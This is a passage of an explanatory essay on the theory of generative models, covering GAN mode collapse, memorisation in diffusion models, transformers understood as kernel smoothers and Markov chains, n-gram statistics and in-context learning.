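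For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million pictures, which is few compared with the possible combinations of face, hair, expression, pose and lighting. Showing the discriminator more real pictures doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

This is the same kind of uniform-convergence argument that failed to explain why large classifiers generalise. A small class of functions helps a classifier generalise, but it prevents a GAN's discriminator from distinguishing a large sample from the distribution the sample was drawn from.

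Jensen–Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance could be used to detect the stored pictures, but nobody could measure either reliably from a sample. Arora and colleagues give the example of a bell curve in many dimensions, scaled so that most points lie about 1 from the centre. Two random points are then about 1.4 apart, and even two large samples from the same curve contain hardly any close pairs. The Wasserstein distance between the samples therefore stays above 1, although the true distance is zero.

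The theorem shows that a collapsed generator can score almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. A generator may also score this well with less variety than 100 million, since a particular discriminator may be easier to fool.

### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different pictures a GAN can make by looking for repeats in its output. Repeats become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. For example, in a room of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, although there are 365 dates. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of pictures, had a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked at those pairs for near-duplicates. If batches of size s contain a duplicate about half the time,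 the generator can make roughly s² distinct pictures.

They tested a standard convolutional GAN (DCGAN), a mixture of three such GANs, and ALI, which also trains an encoder to recover the random numbers behind a picture. All three had learned from about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For CIFAR-10 they tested a Stacked GAN, one category at a time:

| Model | Pictures | Batch size for an even chance of a duplicate | Implied number of distinct pictures |
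|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, single or mixture | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. They produced new faces, but not very many different ones.

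These are rough estimates. If all pictures are equally likely, an even chance of a duplicate among 400 implies about 115,000 pictures, not 160,000. Unequal probabilities affect the estimate more. If one face made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would probably contain it at least twice, however varied the rest were. Arora and Zhang point out that such repetition would also be a fault. They compared their results with a general sense of how varied human faces are, rather than with the same test on real photographs.

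The theorem suggests that a larger discriminator should force the generator to produce more varied images. Arora and Zhang made the discriminator up to 64 times larger, keeping the other settings the same, and variety at first grew almost in proportion, then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but it is better evidence for the theorem than the duplicates alone, since a GAN could lack variety for many other reasons.

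*Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2017) proved that adding an encoder, as ALI does, gives an objective that still doesn't prevent collapse. Suppose a few pixels in every photograph are random noise, too few for anyone to see. An encoder can output those pixels as its description of the picture. A generator with a limited stock of stored photographs can then insert its own random numbers at the same pixels, so the discriminator receives matching pairs from both. If ALI really produces more variety, as its million faces suggest, something other than its objective must be responsible.

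Mode collapse is not inevitable, and these experiments date from 2017. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that R3GAN generated all 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits in a standard test. But covering 1,000 combinations is much easier than covering the variety of human faces.

### Fooling every feasible discriminator

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, argue that if a small discriminator misses too much, no larger one of practical size would be enough. Their argument relies on *pseudorandom generators*, which cryptographers use to stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string.

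One of their examples turns 50 random signs, each +1 or −1, into 200. Each output is the product of three inputs and a logical combination of two others, which a small neural network can compute. The generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings of 200 signs, so it covers at most a fraction 2⁻¹⁵⁰ of the target distribution. Changing one sign moves a string a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance between the generator's distribution and the target is at least about 2.

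Chen and colleagues trained discriminators with one to four hidden layers on this example, and none learned to tell the generator's output from random signs. They also proved a general result for continuous data, assuming that suitable pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers widely believe. For many target distributions, there is a fairly small generator whose output stays a fixed distance from the target, but no discriminator of polynomial size can detect the difference. Polynomial size means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. The result holds even with unlimited data and a target that another network could produce exactly.

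The result goes further than Arora and colleagues' because the discriminator can be much larger than the generator. But it is still about generators that someone constructed to deceive, and Chen and colleagues think normal training is very unlikely to find one. They also suggest that matching the distribution may be too strict a goal, since pictures that no efficient program can tell from real ones should be good enough for any practical use. They show that this would also be hard to guarantee, because proving that a suitable generator fools even modest discriminators would solve famous open problems about the limits of computation.

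### Why the optimal rates do not contradict this

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. With n examples, they prove that a suitable Wasserstein GAN has an expected error of at most about

n^(−(β + 1)/(2β + d))

apart from logarithms, and that no method can do better in the worst case. (When the formula would give something smaller than n^(−1/2), the limit is n^(−1/2).) The error is the Wasserstein distance from the truth, and β measures smoothness. The important change from earlier results is in d, which is no longer the number of pixel values but the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. If d is 20 and β is 2, the exponent is −1/8, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. That is expensive, but not absurd like the figures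 for 3,072 pixel values.

This theorem differs from the negative ones in several of its assumptions. The data must come from a smooth function of d hidden coordinates, without corners or self-crossings. The generator must be smooth in the same way, which rules out one that jumps between stored pictures. Like the earlier guarantees for GANs, the theorem also assumes exact training.

The size of the discriminator explains the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues. Stéphanovitch and colleagues build theirs from wavelets, small wave-shaped functions that pick out detail at different scales. They need roughly n^(P/(2β + d)) wavelets, where P is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, again with d = 20 and β = 2, that number has about 600 digits. The negative result covers only discriminators of polynomial size, and Chen and colleagues say that an exponentially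 large one would be enough. Both theorems can therefore be true, but only the negative one applies to networks that could be built.

One idea in the positive theorem does carry over to practice, which is that restricting the discriminator to smoother functions makes the GAN a better estimator. A discriminator that could compute every function of limited slope would detect the gaps between individual training pictures, and the error would shrink only as n^(−1/d). Halving the error would then take about a million times as much data, instead of 256 times as much. A discriminator restricted to smoother functions can't detect those gaps. Stéphanovitch and colleagues offer this to explain Stanczuk and colleagues' finding that Wasserstein GANs work because they fail to measure the Wasserstein distance. The same insensitivity that permits mode collapse therefore also keeps the generator from fitting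 every accident of the sample.

### Training that works before it finishes

In practice, nobody trains the discriminator to perfection before each generator update. If the generator were minimising a divergence, a better-trained discriminator should help, because it would measure that divergence more accurately. But on artificial data, Fedus and colleagues found that ordinary GANs did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10, although penalising steep slopes in the discriminator reduced the problem.

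Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, argue that training must stop before the discriminator is fully optimised. A discriminator with more parameters than there are training pictures can learn to recognise each picture, much as classifiers can memorise random labels. It can then reject everything else, however realistic. Limiting the discriminator's slope, which is the change in its score divided by the distance between two pictures, prevents this, but pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar pictures look to people.

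They illustrate the alternative with a game in which one player chooses x to make

x² + 10xy + y²

small and the other chooses y to make it large. If x stays at 0, the second player just keeps increasing y², and y runs off to infinity. With the step sizes Schäfer and colleagues chose, y grows by 2% per step. But if both players move at once, the first reacts to each change in y, and the pair spirals in towards (0, 0), getting about 4% closer per step on average. At that point, y is in the worst position it could be in, given x. The game is stable there only because both players are still learning.

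Schäfer and colleagues tested whether this happens in GANs by training one on handwritten digits until its pictures were good, then continuing in two ways. When they froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, its loss quickly fell almost to zero. When they kept training both networks, the loss stayed steady for the same number of steps, though it would eventually have diverged. The discriminator was therefore not optimal when the GAN produced good pictures.

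Schäfer and colleagues also experimented on CIFAR-10, removing the slope penalty from a Wasserstein GAN and using a training method in which each network's update takes into account the other's expected next update. This produced the highest score for picture quality in their comparison. These experiments are good evidence that the interaction between the networks matters, but it is less certain why it should favour realistic pictures. They hypothesise that discriminators are quickest to detect the flaws that people would also find most obvious.

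### The perfect solution is a copy

A more basic puzzle is that the training objective depends only on the n training pictures, each with probability 1/n, and not on the distribution of all possible pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof then implies that the best generator reproduces those n pictures equally often and never makes anything else. With a weaker discriminator, other generators may do equally well, but none can do better than one that copies the training set exactly.

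The same is true of diffusion models. To train one, we take a picture x, add random noise of size σ to each pixel to get y, and have a network estimate x from y. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and x. We repeat this at many noise levels, from faint grain to almost pure static. When the trained model makes a new picture, each step moves the noisy image a little towards the network's estimate and lowers the noise level.

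For squared error, the best guess is the average of all the originals that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each is. With n training pictures, that is

best guess = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²)

Suppose that a "picture" is a single number and the training set contains only 0 and 10. Given a noisy value of 4, the best guesses are:

| Noise, σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 10 | Best guess |
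|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

A network that minimised the loss perfectly would only reproduce training pictures, picked at random. At high noise, its guess at the clean picture would be a weighted average of the training set. As the noise fell, nearly all the weight would go to the closest training picture, and the process would end at that picture.

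Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training images, but this is the exception. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Most of them appeared many times in its data. The same year, Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two diffusion models on sets of photographs with no pictures in common. Given enough photographs, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly the same new face. Neither could have copied the face from its own set, so both must have learned something about faces in general. Their agreement is better evidence of learning a distribution than the realism of any single picture.

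### Why diffusion models make new pictures

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli attribute the novelty to two restrictions on the network. Each output pixel depends only on a small patch around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. It is again a weighted average of training data, but each pixel has its own average, taken over small patches from anywhere in any training picture.

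Different parts of the new picture can therefore come from different originals. If a picture had 16 independent patches and each could come from any of 100 photographs, there would be 10³² combinations. Actual patches overlap and must match their neighbours, which rules out most combinations but still leaves far more pictures than the training set contains. Assembling pictures from patches also explains some familiar mistakes, such as extra limbs, because a patch can look right locally without fitting the whole picture.

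The theory predicts individual pictures, not just their average quality. Starting from the same noise as a trained convolutional network, Kamb and Ganguli's formula accounted for at least 90% of the variation in pixel values in the network's typical output, on data sets including CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. That is unusually detailed for a theory of deep learning. But Kamb and Ganguli had to set the patch size at each noise level by comparing the formula with the trained network, so the theory doesn't predict the patch size from the data.

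A second explanation is the length of training. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues, in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), found that a network learns to make good new pictures after a number of steps that hardly depends on the size of the training set. It starts to copy training pictures only later, after a number of steps proportional to that size. If copying began after 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs, it would begin after about 3 million with 10,000. The period between the two gets longer as the data set grows, and above a certain size, which depends on the network, copying never begins.

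They found this pattern in experiments on small pictures of faces and derived it mathematically for a simpler network, in which training adjusts only the last layer. A network quickly learns broad features shared by many pictures, but takes much longer to learn the details needed to reproduce a particular picture. So a network with enough parameters to memorise all its training pictures can still produce new ones if training stops before it learns those details.

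Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, had proved something similar for a simplified GAN, in which training adjusts the probability of every picture directly and the discriminator is a kernel function. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and setting the dimension aside, the error after training time t is at most

1/√t + t/√n

The first term is the error from what the model has yet to learn, and the second is the error from fitting the sample. With a million examples, the total is 0.33 at t = 10, falls to 0.19 at t = 63, and rises above 1 by t = 1,000. If training continues, the model eventually reproduces the training set. If training stops at the best time, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, regardless of the number of dimensions. For a model that only copies its examples, halving the error takes about 2^d times as much data,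 where d is the number of dimensions.

Yang and E also dispute Arora and colleagues' reading of the discriminator's weakness. They count it as an advantage, because a discriminator that can hardly tell a sample from the distribution it came from does little to push the model towards that particular sample. The two readings are compatible, since a discriminator can be too weak to make the model either produce varied outputs or copy its training data.

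All of these explanations use statistical ideas. Stopping early to avoid overfitting is an old technique that works much like a ridge penalty. Statisticians, notably Julian Besag in 1974, have also modelled pictures and maps by assuming that each point depends mainly on its neighbours. The weighted average that leads to copying is a textbook application of Bayes' rule. But the older theory did not explain which solutions a given network and training method favour. A statistician who knew only the objective and the data would predict copying, and would have to study the network and its training to find out why it doesn't happen.

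The account of those preferences is also incomplete. Kamb and Ganguli's formula accounted for only about three-quarters of the variation on CIFAR-10 when they compared it with a network that includes attention, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture.

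## Is a transformer only a kernel smoother and a Markov chain?

Statisticians describe transformers in two ways that make them seem less impressive. Attention is kernel smoothing, a method from 1964, and a language model with a limited context is a Markov chain, an idea from the early twentieth century. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, but neither explains why transformers predict text so well.

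### Attention on three tokens

A language model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and adds information about the token's position. Attention multiplies the resulting vector x by three tables of learned weights to get three new vectors:

query q = xW_q, key k = xW_k, value v = xW_v

To update a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with each key, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. These scores determine a weighted average of the values:

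output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the number of coordinates in a key, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the text is "the river bank" and the query for "bank" is (1, 2). With made-up keys and values, the calculation is:

| Token | Key | q·k | exp(q·k/√2) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1) | 3 | 8.34 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
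| bank | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.03 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

The output is about (3.1, 0.2). If the first coordinate stands for water and the second for money, the value for "bank" is split evenly between them, but the output is nearly all water. In a real model, the coordinates seldom have such clear meanings. The model adds the output to its existing vector for "bank". A language model also hides later tokens, so the update for "river" can use "the" and "river" but not "bank".

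### The same formula in 1964

E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a way to estimate an outcome at a new point x₀ from known examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). To price a flat, for instance, one can average the prices of flats already sold, giving more weight to similar ones:

estimate = Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x₀) / Σ K(xⱼ, x₀)

The kernel K is a non-negative function that measures similarity. Now let x₀ be the vector for "bank", let the xᵢ be the vectors for all three tokens, and choose

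K(xᵢ, x₀) = exp(x₀W_q · xᵢW_k/√d) and yᵢ = xᵢW_v

Substituting these into Nadaraya and Watson's formula gives the attention formula exactly. In the example, the kernel values are 1.00, 8.34 and 2.03, as shown in the table. The formula for a diffusion model's best guess is a kernel smoother too, with a kernel based on the distance between the noisy picture and each training picture.

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) seems to have been the first paper to publish this result. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached it separately, as he describes in his notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). He had read the original transformer paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but he couldn't see what attention was for until he recognised it as kernel smoothing. He considers the name "attention" a joke at best, because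 human attention is selective and this formula gives some weight to every token.

Attention's kernel is unusual. Shalizi's definition requires a kernel to be largest when the two points are identical, but in the example "bank" gives "river" four times as much weight as it gives itself. Two tokens also needn't give each other equal weight. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the strict definition of a kernel in machine learning requires symmetry and positive semi-definiteness, and that attention need not satisfy either. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn any kernel of this irregular kind. The asymmetry may not matter much in practice, since Tsai and colleagues got similar results on translation and text prediction with symmetric kernels.

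Tsai and colleagues also used the kernel view to improve the transformer's design. Kernel smoothing ignores the order of its data, so a transformer needs separate information about position. The original transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, but they argued that multiplying one kernel for content by another for position makes more sense. Their version matched the best existing model with less computation. They found that leaving position out of the values consistently helped.

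### What the equation leaves out

Nadaraya and Watson wanted to estimate an unknown function from observed outcomes. In attention, learned values take the place of those outcomes. Training adjusts them, together with the embeddings and the kernel, to lower the loss at the end of the network.

Attention also averages over the tokens in the current context rather than over the training data, which is why it matters for learning a new task from the prompt. One could build a language model that finds every passage in the training text resembling the current one and averages what came next. Shalizi begins with this idea, then points out that a trained model doesn't keep its training text. Classical theorems about kernel smoothing describe how the estimate approaches the truth as observed examples accumulate, so they don't establish how accurate a transformer's next-token predictions will be.

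A transformer also contains many kernel smoothers. A fairly small one, with 12 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, has 192, each with its own weights. Each layer combines the outputs of its heads, then passes the vector at each position through a small feed-forward network. The next layer smooths the results, so its kernels compare vectors that already contain information from other tokens. For example, when a later token attends to "bank", the vector there can already indicate a river bank, not just the word.

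As in the small network of logistic regressions, many sets of weights give the same predictions. If we rotate the query (1, 2) and the key (1, 1) by 90 degrees, they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is still 3. Applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every prediction unchanged. Shalizi thinks having so many equivalent solutions makes the parameters harder to interpret but makes it easier to find ones that work.

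He is just as clear about the limits of "it's just kernel smoothing". Many capable researchers worked on kernel methods for years without building anything comparable to a modern language model. If smoothing were the main reason for the transformer's success, one would expect their systems to have come closer, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had far less data and computing power.

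### A chain with 10^9,623 states

In a *Markov chain*, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state, or on the last k states if the chain has order k. A language model with a context window of K tokens predicts the next token from at most the last K tokens, so its output is a chain of order at most K. It is also a first-order chain if we count the whole window as one state, as the blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* explains.

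*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats any model that predicts one token at a time as a Markov chain, in which each state is a text that fits in the model's window. Suppose there are only two tokens, 0 and 1, and the window holds three. There are two possible texts of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, so the chain has 14 states. From 011, the model drops the oldest token and adds a new one, so it can move only to 110 or 111, and every other transition from 011 has probability zero.

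Zekri and colleagues proved that such a chain has a unique *stationary distribution*. If the model generates text for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the prompt. They trained a tiny transformer with this vocabulary and window, and its chain settled after about 300 steps. Raising the *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, cut this to 30 steps. At a low temperature, the chain hadn't settled after a million steps.

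For a real model the theorem has little practical content. Their limit on the distance from the stationary distribution after n steps is

(1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1), with n/K rounded down

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, there are 50,000^2,048, or about 10^9,623, full windows. The probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so ε is at most 10^−9,623, and the limit hardly shrinks until the model has written about 10^9,626 tokens.

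The same number rules out fitting a Markov chain the classical way, by counting how often each state follows another. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, whose vocabulary is slightly larger, has about 10^9,632 possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Almost every long context a model encounters is new, so its count is zero.

The explanation must therefore lie in how the network shares information between contexts. In a course outline that DeLong quotes in *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT*, Shalizi describes language models as "high-order parametric Markov models fit by maximum likelihood". The word "parametric" is important because contexts share parameters, so what the network learns from "the tired dog" also affects its prediction after "the sleepy dog".

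Zekri and colleagues try to show how much this helps. Counting needs data in proportion to the number of states, which grows as T^K for a vocabulary of T tokens. In their theorem, the data a transformer needs grows only in proportion to T. But the theorem assumes zero training error, defined as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities in the contexts seen in training. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, since most contexts occur only once, with a single next token. A model with no error of this kind would already have shared information between contexts perfectly, so the theorem assumes most of what needs explaining.

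Their experiments are more informative. They gave existing language models a sequence from a randomly chosen Markov chain and asked for the next state's probabilities. Gemma 2B did about as well as counting transitions when the chain had three states, and better when it had 700. The 700-state chain was a random walk along a line, so nearby states behaved alike and data about one state could help predict its neighbours. Smoothing the counts over neighbouring states would have been a stronger baseline.

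Sharing can also do harm. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers on artificial languages in which the next symbol depends on the last few. Transformers can represent any such language exactly, but when the probabilities for each context were arbitrary, they learned the language less well than methods based on counting. In such a language, knowing what follows one context doesn't help predict what follows another. Transformers thus succeed on real text partly because similar contexts there tend to have similar continuations.

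### How much can short phrases predict?

The simplest Markov models of text are *n-gram models*, which predict a token from the n − 1 tokens before it by counting what followed those tokens in the training data. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how closely such counts could reproduce a transformer's predictions. He trained one model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger one on Wikipedia.

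Each of his rules looks at up to seven recent tokens and keeps, drops or blanks out each one. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third counts what followed "the", any single token, and "dog". For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both had the same favourite next token:

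| Rules allowed | Same top token, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the longest phrase found in the training data | 57% | 44% |
| Best choice of phrase length | 65% | 53% |
| Best choice, with tokens dropped | 71% | 59% |
| Best choice, with tokens dropped or blanked out | 79% | 68% |

The rules sometimes reproduced the transformer's mistakes. When a story said that Roxy loved to climb, both the transformer and the best rule predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to".

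Nguyen calls this a description of the transformer, not an explanation, because he chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer. With several hundred rules to choose from, some would match that answer by luck. He therefore also compared the full probabilities, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap). The best rules had an average distance of 0.27 on TinyStories, which is fairly close, but 0.39 on Wikipedia.

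The rule in the top row of the table is a fairer test of whether a transformer is an n-gram model, because it wasn't chosen after the fact. It disagreed with the transformer on 43% of tokens in the stories and 56% in Wikipedia. Better n-gram models exist, but Nguyen left them out for simplicity. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that carefully smoothed n-grams can predict text fairly accurately on their own when n is large.

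N-gram statistics seem to be part of what a transformer learns. In Nguyen's experiments, the transformer's predictions moved closer to rules based on a few tokens early in training. They then moved away from those rules and towards rules based on more tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a similar progression in five copies of a small GPT-2 model. *Bigram Subnetworks* locates the parameters inside trained transformers that are necessary and sufficient for predicting from the previous token alone.

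Nguyen found that his rules fit a model with 1.4 billion parameters about as well as one with 160 million, though both are tiny by current standards. He doubts that the rules could account for a model that writes a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request. He speculates that such a model might still be using more abstract statistics, about categories of words instead of particular words.

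### One bit of memory

Shalizi's most interesting objection to language models doesn't depend on how well they handle real text. It uses an artificial source called the *even process*, which has two hidden states:

- In state A, toss a fair coin. Either write 0 and stay in A, or write 1 and go to B.
- In state B, always write 1 and return to A.

There is therefore always an even number of 1s between any two 0s, so 0110 can occur but 010 can't. Predicting the next symbol only requires remembering whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, which takes a single bit. But no Markov chain of finite order over the 0s and 1s can represent the process exactly, as *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) also points out. If the last k symbols are all 1s, the state of a chain of order k doesn't include where the run began. When k is even,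 the chain's best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 2/3, although the true probability is either 1/2 or 1.

This rarely matters if k is large. For even k, the chance that the last k symbols are all 1s is 2^(−k/2), or 3% for ten symbols and about 10^−308 for 2,048. The bigger problem is learning the process. A table of counts for k = 10 needs 232 rows, one for each sequence that can occur, and for k = 20 it needs 28,656. Someone who knew about the two states would only have to estimate the bias of one coin. Shalizi argues that a language model given more data and a longer window would keep adding special rules for longer contexts and could never switch to the simpler description.

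That conclusion is too strong. Being a chain of order k limits which tokens a model can use, but not how it uses them. Within its window, a transformer could find the last 0 and work out whether the number of 1s since then is odd or even, without a separate rule for each context. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas found that transformers consistently learned one of two such mechanisms when trained on a related task, tracking the order of objects through a series of swaps. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) also addresses whether trained networks track hidden states.

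A limited window may be less of a handicap than the even process suggests. *Effective Context in Transformers* (2026) notes that if a source is a Markov chain of order k, the lowest achievable loss stops improving once the window reaches k tokens. In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026), Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues cover sources with hidden states, for which any finite window may be too short. They prove that the error from cutting off the past shrinks exponentially with window length if old observations gradually lose their relevance. If each extra token reduced the error by 10%, a window of 100 tokens would reduce it to about 0.003% of its starting value.

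The proof requires every hidden state to be able to produce every symbol, which excludes the even process because state B never produces a 0. It also uses a transformer with one more layer than there are tokens in the window, so a window of 2,048 tokens would take 2,049 layers. It relies on a special training method, not ordinary gradient descent. The result shows that a finite window can be enough in principle, but it is weaker evidence about the networks people actually train.

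### Writing the memory down

A language model can reread its own output, which gives it another way to keep the missing bit. Suppose it writes E or O after each symbol of the even process, according to whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. The sequence 0111 becomes

0 E 1 O 1 E 1 O

and the final O means that the next symbol must be 1. To write the next letter, the model needs only the previous letter and the symbol after it. To write the next symbol, it needs only the latest letter. The annotated text is therefore a Markov chain of order two, even though the 0s and 1s alone aren't a Markov chain of any finite order. Shalizi's mathematical point still holds, but a model that writes intermediate steps can get around it with a window of two tokens.

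Training can find this kind of solution, at least in a small network. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, studied a transformer with one attention layer and a linear layer. It can't learn to tell in a single pass whether a sequence contains an even number of b's, but they proved that gradient descent can teach it to do so in written steps. The same network also easily learns to tell whether the first and last tokens of a sequence are the same, and it can then solve the harder task one step at a time without further training. This works because updating an odd-or-even count only requires comparing two bits, the count so far (1 if odd) and the new symbol (1 if b). The new count is even if the bits match and odd if they differ.

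Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation that a computer program can, if the number of steps it can write is unlimited and its window is long enough. The window acts as a queue. At each step the transformer reads the oldest token, adds an updated one at the end and drops the oldest, so the contents of the program's memory keep circulating through the window. Apart from constant factors, a transformer with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a program can solve with s cells of memory.

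The transformer has to write a great many tokens to do this. A program that uses 1,000 cells and runs for a million steps could take on the order of a billion tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how to reduce that number by running each token through the same layers several times. Ten passes per token would cut both the window length and the number of tokens by a factor of about ten.

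These proofs are about hand-built networks and don't show that training on text would produce anything similar. Li and Wang's version of attention also puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens, which ordinary attention only approximates. But the proofs do show that calling a language model a finite Markov chain tells us little about what it can do. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory also has a finite number of possible states, and what it does next depends only on its current state and its input, but this doesn't explain what the laptop can do.

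### Could an older method do as well?

Shalizi makes the same concession about Markov models as about kernels. Finite-order Markov models of text are old, and simple enough for students to write one in a first programming course. Researchers have tried many refinements, such as varying the length of the context and pooling data from similar contexts, but he knows of none that came close to today's language models. He wants an explanation of why fitting a Markov model with a transformer works so much better than the other methods, and thinks it should include a test of what those methods could do with the same resources.

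His candidate is Lempel–Ziv, the compression method behind the program gzip. It reads through a text, repeatedly adding the shortest new sequence to a dictionary, and encodes the text by referring to that dictionary. As in the compression bounds, a description of b bits corresponds to a probability of about 2^−b. If "the cat" takes 20 bits and "the cat sat" takes 22, the implied probability of "sat" after "the cat" is 2^−2, or 25%. So a compression program can also generate text.

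Information theorists have proved that, with unlimited data, Lempel–Ziv compresses text from any stable random source as well as any method could, which is equivalent to achieving the lowest possible average loss in next-token prediction. The theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes, and a transformer may need far less for the kind of text people write. Shalizi proposes giving Lempel–Ziv as much memory as a large language model uses for its parameters, building its dictionary from the same training text, and putting the result in a chatbot. He expects its average loss to be comparable to the language model's if the web contains enough text for the guarantee to take effect, but he is more curious about how the two would compare in other ways.

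By December 2024, the closest experiment he had found used ordinary gzip, without the extra memory. A full-scale version would help to show how much of a language model's ability comes from the amount of text it is trained on and how much comes from the way a transformer shares information between contexts.

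## How does a transformer learn a new task from its prompt?

Given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will usually continue with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. This is *in-context learning*, which means performing a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the network's parameters.

In the classical picture, learning ends once training has fitted a function. Efron's regression, for example, applies the same formula to every baby. A trained transformer is also one fixed function, but its input can be a whole data set. If we replace the French examples with "house → houses, cat → cats, dog →", the same network produces a plural. Each set of examples gives a different rule for the next word, so the fitted function is itself a learning procedure.

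### Linear regression in a prompt

The French example comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). It is a weak test of learning because a language model's training text already contains plenty of French and English, so the examples may only indicate which familiar task to perform. Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers on numbers instead of text. For each training prompt, they drew a new random linear function, f(x) = w·x, with 20 weights. The prompt listed random inputs and their outputs, and a transformer with 9.5 million parameters learned to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

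They then tested the transformer on new functions, scaling the error so that always answering zero would give about 1. The error of least squares drops to zero after 20 examples, because 20 examples without noise are enough to determine 20 weights. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Averaging the outputs of the most similar examples did far worse.

The transformer can't have done this just by memorizing the functions it was trained on. It had seen 32 million of them, but even the best match would have given an error of around 0.2. Another transformer, trained on only 10,000 functions, did about as well, although its best match would have given an error of around 0.5.

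Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on harder kinds of function. When only three of the 20 weights were non-zero, the transformer beat least squares and roughly matched the Lasso, a regression method designed for such cases. On small decision trees, it beat standard tree-growing and boosting. But the transformer had an advantage there because it had trained on a huge number of trees from the same source, while the other methods had only the examples in the prompt.

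### Four answers to one prompt

A prompt with two example pairs can show what a transformer might be computing. Suppose the (x, y) pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the transformer must predict y at x = 3. Suppose also that the data come from y = wx + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25.

Least squares estimates the slope as Σxy/Σx² = (2 + 6)/(1 + 4) = 1.6. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the denominator, which pulls the slope towards zero. With a penalty equal to the noise variance, here 0.25, it gives 8/5.25 = 1.52. If slopes follow a standard normal distribution, this is also the Bayesian estimate, the average of all possible slopes weighted by their probability given the examples.

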